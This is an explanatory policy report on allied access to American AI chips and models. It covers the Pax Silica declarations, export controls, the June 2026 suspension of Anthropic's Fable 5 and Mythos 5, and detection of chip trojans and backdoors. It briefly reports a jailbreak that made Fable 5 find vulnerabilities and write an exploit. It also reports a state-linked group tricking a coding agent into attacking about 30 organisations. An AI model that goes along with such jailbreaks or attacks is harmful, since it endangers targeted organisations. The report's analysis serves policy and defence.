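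An American official defended the idea by arguing that a country cannot credibly be a trusted partner in one technology system while joining a Chinese initiative with a competing vision. According to *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026), the threatened penalty is exclusion from the investment opportunities that members share. This threat is weak while there are few such investments. A threat to delay chip licences would be much stronger, but neither the declaration nor the reported letter contains one.

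The request in the letter goes beyond the declaration Kazakhstan signed, which does not forbid it to join another organisation. If the State Department treats the signature as a promise of loyalty, other governments may reasonably wonder what other unwritten commitments it thinks they have made.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On November 15, 2026, the United States signed a more specific text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), it defines two kinds of asset to protect. Sensitive technologies include software, materials, know-how and manufacturing capacity that would give a hostile country military or economic power. Critical infrastructure includes the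 ports, energy networks and digital systems the supply chain relies on.

The signatories proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, the use of AI in industry, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. They also called for stronger enforcement of each country's own protective rules. But they created no tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). There is also no common list of controlled goods, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). Japan and South Korea could therefore both honour the declaration while one allowed a sale to China that the other refused.

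凤凰网, citing the Financial Times, also reports that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission expected to sign within days, though some EU members feared that the broad wording would limit Europe's freedom to make its own technology policy. On November 25, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, still counted only nine partners and called them "an exclusive small circle".

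The declaration gave Singapore's buyers little protection. BIS filed the rule requiring licences for chips going to Singapore the day after the signing.

The table compares Pax Silica's texts with arrangements that have more force.

| Arrangement | What it requires | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence for a named buyer | Limits on quantity and users, security measures, reports | BIS, under American law |
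| Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools | Government permission for listed exports | The Dutch and Japanese governments |
| Gulf investment promises | Money for American projects | No court, but BIS can hold back later licences |
| Pax Silica Declaration | Best efforts to cooperate and share technology | Nobody |
| AI opportunity declaration | A shared outlook | Nobody |
| San Francisco Declaration | Cooperation on agreed kinds of asset | Nobody |

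### Matching controls on chipmaking tools

The most valuable thing the United States has obtained from its allies is their help in keeping chipmaking machines from China. American toolmakers compete with ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan at several steps of chipmaking. If only American companies had to stop selling to China, they would lose sales, and Chinese factories could still buy some of the same equipment from these competitors.

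The Dutch government has not let ASML ship EUV machines to China since 2019. Japan and the Netherlands extended their export controls after an understanding with the United States in early 2023. Japan began to require permission to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands began to require it for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, the best of the older kind that SMIC uses in place of EUV. It added two older models in 2024. Toolmakers that break these national laws face penalties.

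In return, the allies kept control over their own companies. When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan and about 30 other countries, but not from South Korea or Taiwan. An ally can thus avoid having American officials write its controls by writing them itself. This benefit is more definite than any in the Pax Silica texts.

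Export controls still had large gaps. In October 2025 the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China found that Chinese buyers had spent $38 billion on chipmaking equipment from the five largest American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers in 2024, much of it legally. Members of Congress responded in 2026 with the MATCH Act, a bill that would give allies a deadline to match American controls and apply American rules to their companies' machines if they missed it. The bill would also restrict maintenance of machines that Chinese factories already own. These machines need regular service and spare parts, so withdrawing both could reduce China's chip output sooner than a ban on new sales.

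American law could apply to ASML because its machines contain American parts, including light sources from its subsidiary in California. Supporters of the bill say that years of negotiation have left too many loopholes. But for the Dutch, the bill would turn a voluntary bargain into an order and cost ASML sales in one of its largest markets. It would also give ASML a reason to remove American parts from its machines, which would take many years but would weaken the legal authority the bill relies on.

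### Other demands on partners

The UAE's promises cover the rest of what the United States usually wants, which is investment, distance from China and protection against diversion. Meeting these demands can make it harder for a country to keep an alternative supplier. A Gulf fund that spends heavily in America has less to spend on its own second source, and a government that removes Huawei equipment gives up a supplier it might need if American policy changed.

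Shipment tracking could make some of the demands easier to accept. Bean suggests that the system planned for Panama could also help enforce export controls on chips and minerals. A Brazilian company might be glad to share more information about its cargo in exchange for fewer delays at the border. But the United States would hold records of other countries' trade, so the partners would need to agree on who may see them. Bureaucracy Times raises the same concern, as well as the question of how a company left off the list of trusted shippers by mistake could get that corrected.

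### Proposals to serve American buyers first

Even a partner with a licence may have to wait, because chips and memory are scarce. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. The Senate added it to its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. Amazon and Microsoft, which buy huge numbers of chips, supported it. Nvidia opposed it and denied that foreign sales deprived American customers. House and Senate negotiators left the act out of the final law that December.

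BIS adopted part of the idea a month later, when it required sellers of H200s to China to certify that the exports would not delay American orders. This condition does not apply to sales to Japan or the UAE, and it could help them slightly, since a chip that Nvidia cannot send to China may go to another foreign buyer. A rule that put American customers ahead of all foreign buyers would hurt them. American companies already own most of the world's AI computing power and could absorb much of a year's production, so partners could have unrestricted permission to buy chips and still receive few.

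### Do shared supply chains protect allies?

Bean argues that no country, including the United States, can secure the whole supply chain alone. On this view, each partner contributes what it does best and is protected because the others need it. The Netherlands contributes ASML's chipmaking machines, South Korea contributes memory and Australia contributes minerals. If the United States cut off the Dutch, it would endanger its access to the machines that its own chips depend on.

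This protects some members much better than others. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, the partnership signals that Washington will favour allies that control important bottlenecks. Costa Rica has nothing comparable to ASML to use as leverage if Washington threatens it. The partnership combines a common declaration with separate bilateral agreements, so most members deal with Washington alone, where the difference in size matters most. The five countries with the strongest positions in chips could bargain together, but Pax Silica gives them no procedure for doing so.

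French and Chinese sources argue that the dependence is one-sided. Ding Chun of Fudan University told Tao, in an interview published by Global Times, that the United States could restrict Europe's own exports and press Europe to buy more American products. Global Times belongs to the Chinese state and has an interest in dividing the allies, but the MATCH Act shows that the warning about export restrictions is realistic. Buying Chinese chips would not solve the problem, because China also restricts exports to countries it has disputes with.

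American policy has also been hard to predict. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* criticises the United States for announcing H200 sales to China in the same week that it asked its partners to unite over supply chains. The Elcano Royal Institute took those sales as a sign that Washington no longer thought it essential to slow its competitors. Eleven months later, BIS restricted the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and data centre operators in partner countries had to change their plans.

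In the model by Clayton and colleagues, a dominant supplier gains from promising restraint in advance. The United States could make such a promise through Pax Silica, for example by guaranteeing a year's notice before it tightens a licence, or by guaranteeing that customers can finish any data centre it has already approved. The Pax Silica declaration contains neither guarantee, and it offers no compensation to a partner that loses its supply.

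## What happened when allies lost access to American AI models in June 2026?

America's allies have no guarantee of access to American AI models either. On June 12, 2026, less than two weeks before the second Pax Silica summit, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline for everyone, including Americans. Fable 5 returned on July 1, but the EU's cybersecurity agency did not start testing Mythos 5 until September.

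### From release to return

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. They share an underlying model that can find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only through Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use such models to secure their systems. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through the programme in early June.

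The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and took effect at once. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the government's security concern. Access then changed in stages:

| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | The general public | Selected Glasswing partners |
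| June 12 to 26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 to 30 | No customers | Approved American organisations |
| From July 1 | The general public | Approved American organisations, with others to follow |

### Why a prompt might count as an export

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order as an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department does not have to publish such a letter or invite comments on it. Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep goods and technology from the military intelligence services of countries such as China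 and Russia. The government had never used these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

The order applied to foreigners living in the United States because sharing controlled technology or source code with them can count as an export, known as a "deemed export". Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so an Indian engineer in California with a green card could legally have kept using Fable 5, but a colleague on a work visa could not.

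It is doubtful that using a model releases any technology under export law. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) distinguishes control of a model's parameters from control of its answers and of access to the running model. The parameters fit export law best, because anyone who copies them can run the model. But a customer in Paris who types a prompt receives only an answer, and the parameters stay on Anthropic's servers. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

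The government could reply that foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. It could also argue that certain answers are themselves controlled technology, such as those that contain information needed to build a controlled hacking tool. This second argument would justify blocking those answers, but a ban on all foreign use also blocks requests to translate a letter or plan a holiday. To justify that, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers.

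No court seems likely to decide soon whether remote use is an export. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, but the department withdrew the order a week later. When BIS restricted rented computing power in November, it avoided the question by requiring licences for the chips.

### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. An American bank might have one account for staff from twenty countries, and the order covered the foreigners among them even if they worked in New York. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Any delay would have breached it, so the company disabled both models for all customers.

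The government may have wanted this result. *The Anthropic episode*, by Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, cites reports that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for everyone, and gave it 90 minutes. Christakis argues that no American law offered a quick way to recall a model from Americans. Officials therefore turned to export law, which restricts foreigners. The United States had made the same distinction in the 1990s, when it limited exports of strong encryption but let Americans use it freely at home.

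Customers who reached the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft lost them at the same time, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic. A German company that rented Fable 5 from two cloud providers therefore still depended on a single supplier. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, some businesses had already built the models into their daily operations, and their work stopped mid-task.

Anthropic's older models kept running, so most customers had to use a weaker model but did not lose service entirely. Cyber defenders lost more, because none of the older models on general sale could match Mythos 5 at finding flaws. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists NATO and European governments among those cut off. It also lists ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but elsewhere describes ENISA as still negotiating for access when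 the order came.

### The disputed security threat

The government acted after learning of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the technique gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his account, the government imposed the order only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

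Anthropic thought the finding was minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's tests, weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could also write the same exploit, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5. If these tests are right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did nothing to keep this particular ability from Chinese intelligence.

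Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but its account has some outside support. Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document that prompted the alarm misleading. The government's broader worry was still reasonable, because Anthropic itself had called Mythos too risky to distribute widely and expects someone to eventually find a jailbreak that defeats most of the safeguards at once.

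Some observers suspected a political motive, because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over military uses of its models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, also quotes Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who briefly served in the Trump administration. Ball could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. He was astonished that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would ban Britons from using American models.

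To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests.

### Exemptions for trusted partners

On June 26 Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, and also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The original order had restricted access by nationality, but the exemption depended on the user's employer. A French engineer at an approved American power company could use Mythos 5, while a power company in France could not.

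The same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. It did so at the administration's request, without an export order.

Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models on June 30. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) quotes his letter as saying that a licence was "no longer required" for exports or deemed exports of them. But Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to more Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. The government therefore kept some influence over who could use the model after the licence requirement ended.

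### How allied governments responded

The European Commission objected more to the treatment of allies than to restricting a dangerous model. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's digital policy, said Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*). The Commission then held talks with the White House about access.

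Britain asked for an exemption. A source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, and American officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the order for everyone, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

At the G7 summit that France hosted in mid-June, French president Emmanuel Macron warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched off access like a light, according to Newsday. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that he also discussed with other leaders and technology executives how to offer the best models through trusted partners. French politicians from the far right to the far left called for more national control over AI. Many Europeans had long feared that American technology contained a "kill switch". Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European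 Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that the episode showed sovereignty "was never abstract".

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed nobody for the shutdown but said it would be wrong to accept it without diversifying. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*).

### Decisions and declarations

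Much of what looked like a response to the cut-off had begun earlier, though the cut-off strengthened the case for it. Canada launched its national AI strategy on June 4, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026). The European Commission had also presented its plans for technological sovereignty before the episode, WOKV reports. According to Fortune (2026), the European Parliament had already replaced Google with the French search engine Qwant, and Germany, France and the Netherlands had begun moving public bodies away from Microsoft.

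| Step | Type | Link to the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| European moves away from Google and Microsoft | Purchasing decisions | Made earlier |
| Canada's AI strategy | Government decision | Made earlier |
| French calls to support the AI developer Mistral | Declarations | Direct response |
| G7 discussion of trusted partners | Talks | Direct response |
| Anthropic's promises to the US government | Company decision | Mostly a response |
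| ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 | Access granted in September | Talks began before the cut-off |

The most concrete changes strengthened the American government's position. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Allied governments received no comparable promises in the settlement.

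Allies' access remained uneven. When ENISA began testing Mythos 5, it still could not use the newer Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June release, but Anthropic left it out of the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1.

Rival developers used the episode in their marketing. China's Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the order, and Japan's Sakana advertised a model "without the risk of export controls". Lawfare treats these releases as responses to the order. The advertising may have been a response, but Z.ai must have started developing GLM-5.2 before the order. CEPA, an American think tank, writes that European and Asian customers are now looking for more reliable suppliers. Looking takes little effort, though, and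 many customers may have gone back to Fable 5 in July.

### The argument of *Sovereign by necessity*

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the episode that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that a producer state can now withdraw that access. Most countries cannot solve this problem by training their own frontier models.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign by a group it linked to the Chinese state. The group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations and doing 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best public models of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as those of 18 months earlier, at about £65 per attempt. Attackers may keep their models when defenders lose theirs, because open-weight models remain available. In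 British and American tests, one such model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models.

The case against national frontier models is that countries can afford to copy older models but not to keep up with the newest. The cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate it rises about 14-fold in three years, so a country that matched the leaders once would soon need a much larger budget to do it again. Meanwhile, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, so the computing power needed to match an older model falls by more than 95% over three years.

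Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that important users have at least two independent suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, keep an open-weight model stored in their own country, and practise switching to it. Running such a model need not be expensive. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $40,000 for an Nvidia B300, 64 chips would cost about $2.6 million. A national service for government and critical infrastructure would need many such systems, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that it would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

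Their argument is weakest in linking the loss of a frontier model to insecurity. They acknowledge that most successful intrusions exploit basic failings, such as default passwords and unpatched software, and that much defensive work does not need the best model. They cite no attack that succeeded because defenders lost access in June. They also acknowledge that they are generalising from one episode, and that much of their evidence about attacks comes from Anthropic's reports on the misuse of its own model.

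The case for a stored fallback is stronger because it does not depend on how likely another export order is. A fallback would also help if a developer went bankrupt, raised its prices sharply or withdrew a model for commercial reasons.

### The International Criminal Court's email

An earlier dispute over access to American technology involved a single user. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against officials of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The first target was the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

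Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but confirmed that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. Both sides accept that Khan lost access, but it is disputed whether Microsoft cut him off or the court disconnected him to protect everyone else's service. Many European politicians nevertheless describe the case as Microsoft cutting off the court.

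The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package backed by the German government. This was a firmer response than most that followed the Anthropic episode, which makes sense. The sanctions singled out the court's officials and had no obvious end, while Anthropic's customers lost a new model for less than three weeks. Office software is also easier to replace than a frontier model.

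Sanctions imposed by other governments can also lead American companies to suspend services. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara sued.

### Is allied access unreliable?

The direct cost of the June interruption was probably small for most countries. The invented country from earlier gets 10 billion a year from an AI service, so losing the whole service for 18 days would cost it about 500 million. If older models still provided 90% of the value, the loss would be about 50 million. The episode matters more for what it suggests about the chance of a longer cut-off, or one that covers every American model.

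There is a strong case that allies' access to American models is unreliable. The US government gave allies no warning, published no criteria and refused Britain an exemption, and the first customers to regain access were American. Christakis may well be right that Europe was not the target, but allies lose the service even when a cut-off is not aimed at them, and good relations with Washington protect them less against a measure adopted for other reasons.

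The quick reversal is weaker evidence that allies have influence. Allies pressed the White House, and after meeting Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit, Trump said he no longer saw the company as a national security threat. But Anthropic and its American customers also wanted the models back. The published settlement consists of a new safeguard and promises to the US government. It includes no concession that mainly benefits allies, such as a promise of advance notice, which would be clearer evidence of their influence.

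Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI models to GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States kept the ability to deny civilian users the signal in a crisis, and that possibility was enough for Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. The comparison explains why a reversal may not restore trust, but frontier AI is much harder to duplicate than satellite navigation. Galileo and its Russian and Chinese counterparts together cost tens of billions of dollars, while a single one-gigawatt AI data centre costs nearly $40 billion and needs new chips every few years.

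Anthropic's inability to tell foreigners from Americans also helped the allies. It meant that the order shut out American companies too, so keeping it in place hurt the United States. If developers learn to verify nationality reliably, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and the US government would have less reason to lift it quickly.

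## Can a buyer tell whether a foreign chip or model is safe to use?

A supplier that never cuts off a customer may still spy on it. For decades the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. The agencies weakened the machines so they could read customers' messages, as the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed in 2020. Some customers grew suspicious, but most kept buying.

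A buyer of AI chips or models can check that the product performs as advertised and can detect some kinds of tampering. But the buyer has no practical way to show that a chip with billions of transistors, or a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, contains no hidden function.

### Where tampering could enter

| Stage | What someone could change | Who has the opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Add a circuit with a hidden function | The designer's staff, or suppliers of design software and ready-made circuit blocks |
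| Fabrication | Alter the finished layout, or the masks that the factory prints it from | Foundry staff, or someone who intercepts the files |
| Packaging and assembly | Swap or add a component | Assemblers and shippers |
| Firmware | Alter the built-in software that starts and controls the chip | The maker, or a thief with its signing keys |
| Updates | Add a function after the buyer has finished testing | The maker, or a hacker inside its systems |
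| Model training | Teach the model to misbehave | The developer, or anyone who can plant material in its training data |

Updates are the easiest stage to overlook. In 2020 Russian hackers added malicious code to an update of network software from the American company SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The update carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature, which proved where it came from but not that it was harmless.

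### Why a clean test result is weak evidence

In a functional test, a laboratory runs inputs through the chip and compares the outputs with the correct ones. If the chip passes a million random tests, the buyer can be 95% sure that it fails on fewer than about three in a million random inputs. This is good evidence against accidental faults but poor evidence against deliberate ones, because an attacker can choose to trigger the fault with an input that the laboratory is very unlikely to try.

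Suppose a chip misbehaves only when it receives one particular 64-bit number. There are about 18 billion billion 64-bit numbers, so a laboratory that tried a billion every second would need 585 years to try them all.

A clean result still helps if the test would catch some kinds of tampering. In a hypothetical example where 1% of chips contain a hidden function and a test detects 60% of those, a clean result lowers the chance that a chip has one from 1% to about 0.4%. But if the attacker knew about the test and designed the hidden function to evade it, the chance stays at 1%.

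Supply records show who handled a chip and when. Together with serial numbers and sealed shipments, they make it harder to swap the chip in transit, but they do not help a buyer who distrusts the maker.

Isolating a chip from the internet limits the harm that a hidden function can do. A chip that cannot reach the internet cannot send data to its maker or receive a command to shut down. A training cluster can run without an outside connection, but a chatbot service needs one, though its operator can allow traffic only to approved addresses. An isolated chip could still give wrong answers or stop working on a preset date, and isolation makes it harder to install updates that fix ordinary flaws.

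### A detection study on four chips

A laboratory can also photograph a chip's circuits and compare the images with the design. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method on images of four chips from an earlier experiment. Designers assemble such chips from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits that each do one simple thing. For example, an inverter turns a 1 into a 0, while a buffer passes the 1 on unchanged. An attacker who swaps one for the other can change what the chip does without altering the wiring.

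The electron microscope images show each chip from the back. The metal contacts in each cell appear as a pattern of bright dots. The researchers' software combined 50 examples of each type of cell into a reference pattern. It then compared each cell on the chip with the type specified in the design, and raised an alarm if another type fitted clearly better. The images included 24 swapped cells, six for each chip.

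| Manufacturing process | Swaps found by the new method | False alarms | Swaps found by the earlier method | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 30 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 16 | 6 of 6 | 11 |
| 28 nm | 6 of 6 | 91 | 3 of 6 | 343 |

The new method found all 24 swaps, and the earlier one found 21. But an analyst has to check every alarm, and on the 28-nanometre chip only six of 97 were real. On the 65-nanometre chip, the software misidentified bright specks in the images as contacts so often that it was nearly useless without a second method.

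The perfect detection rate also depends on which cells the earlier experimenters had swapped. Dorschel and colleagues searched for harder cases and found, on all four chips, pairs of cells that do different things but look the same or almost the same. The 28-nanometre chip had five pairs with identical contact patterns. In a processor design that they never manufactured, swapping two such cells disabled the check that keeps ordinary programs out of protected memory, and their method could not have detected the swap.

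Designers can prevent such swaps by leaving look-alike cell types out of the design. Leaving the nine out of the 28-nanometre design increased its size, delay and power use by less than 0.05%. But the designer has to do this before the design goes to the factory, so a buyer can only ask for it.

A foreign buyer of AI chips would have a harder job than the researchers. It would need the design file, which chip companies guard closely. Even with the file, it could learn only whether the chip matches the design. The researchers assume the designer is honest, so their method would not help a Chinese regulator that suspects Nvidia of designing a hidden function into the chip. AI processors also use much finer processes than 28 nanometres, and the researchers expect look-alike cells to become more common as circuits shrink.

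Imaging also destroys the chip, so a laboratory can examine only a sample. If someone had altered 1% of the chips in a large shipment, a laboratory that destroyed 50 would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one altered chip. Raising that chance to 95% would mean destroying about 300 chips, which would cost $12 million at $40,000 each. Altered masks are easier to detect because they change every chip that the factory prints from them.

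### The accusation against the H20

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way to get into a device or control it. About two weeks earlier, the American government had agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip in China again.

The regulator gave two reasons in a statement quoted by TRT World (2025). It said that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. Caixin Global's *CX Briefing* (2025) summarised this as an assertion that both technologies were built into the H20. But a proposal to require tracking in future chips is not evidence that an existing chip has it, and the regulator did not name the experts.

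It demanded an explanation and documents from Nvidia but published no images of suspicious circuits, no firmware code and no record of a chip contacting the company. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, according to Fortune (2025).

Nvidia's denial is weak evidence, because a company that had hidden a backdoor would also deny it. Its incentives are better evidence, because it could lose customers all over the world if a single backdoor were proven. The public evidence does not support the accusation, though the regulator may have had evidence that it kept secret. The Chinese government also wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, which gave it a reason to raise doubts about the H20 whether or not it had found anything.

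### Locating a chip by signal delay

The tracking that worried the regulator can work without a satellite receiver or a map. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance d from the server is at most

d = c × t ÷ 2

where t is the time for the round trip and c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. In 10 milliseconds light covers 3,000 kilometres, so a chip that replies within that time is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which would put the chip within 1,000 kilometres, but a careful inspector uses the larger figure because part of the route could be a radio link.

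Suppose a seller wants to confirm that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a server in Singapore. If the chip replies to the server within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 750 kilometres of Singapore. A chip on the Chinese island of Hainan, almost 2,000 kilometres away, would need at least about 13 milliseconds to reply.

The method works less well near China's borders. If a chip replied to a server in Seoul within 10 milliseconds, it could still be in Beijing, about 950 kilometres away. The seller would need servers closer to the data centre and quicker replies. Every millisecond the chip takes to sign, or the message waits in a queue, adds 150 kilometres to the possible distance.

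A long delay does not prove that the chip is far away, because the message may have taken a roundabout route or the owner may have held it back. Sellers can therefore use the method to clear honest customers, but a slow or missing reply only gives them a reason to inspect. The check also depends on the key staying secret, because a thief who copied it could answer from a different machine in the right place. It does not show who is using the chip, so the result would be the same if a Chinese company rented the chip in Kuala Lumpur.

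Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that estimates a chip's location partly from such delays. Customers choose whether to install it, so a smuggler presumably would not.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a May 2025 bill in Congress, would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals as possible mechanisms.

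The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 lets the department choose among them and gives it up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming could bring smuggled chips back for the day or hide the evidence. If the department relied on company statements alone, the law would add little to the promises buyers already make.

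The bill is close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval it needed, approved it on December 3, 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the defence bill. The text includes the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools and the AI Overwatch Act (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*). The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200, to China for at least 18 months. The House could vote on the defence bill within days of the report by Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*.

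Chip companies disagree with the bill's supporters about whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to journalists' questions about his account, Newsroom America reports.

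They also disagree about how such features would affect sales. The industry association fears that American companies would lose exports. Three security firms, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told congressional leaders in a letter that reliable verification would increase sales and speed up export approvals, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). The firms develop location technology and would profit from the requirement, as they acknowledged in the letter.

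The H20 case supports the industry's fear, because the Chinese regulator cited tracking as grounds for suspicion when it was only a proposal. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China also denounced the chip measures in the defence bill in July 2026. But the Chinese government had other reasons to discourage purchases, so its reaction is weak evidence about buyers elsewhere. A Malaysian data centre that now needs an American licence might accept a chip that proves its location if the proof got the licence approved sooner.

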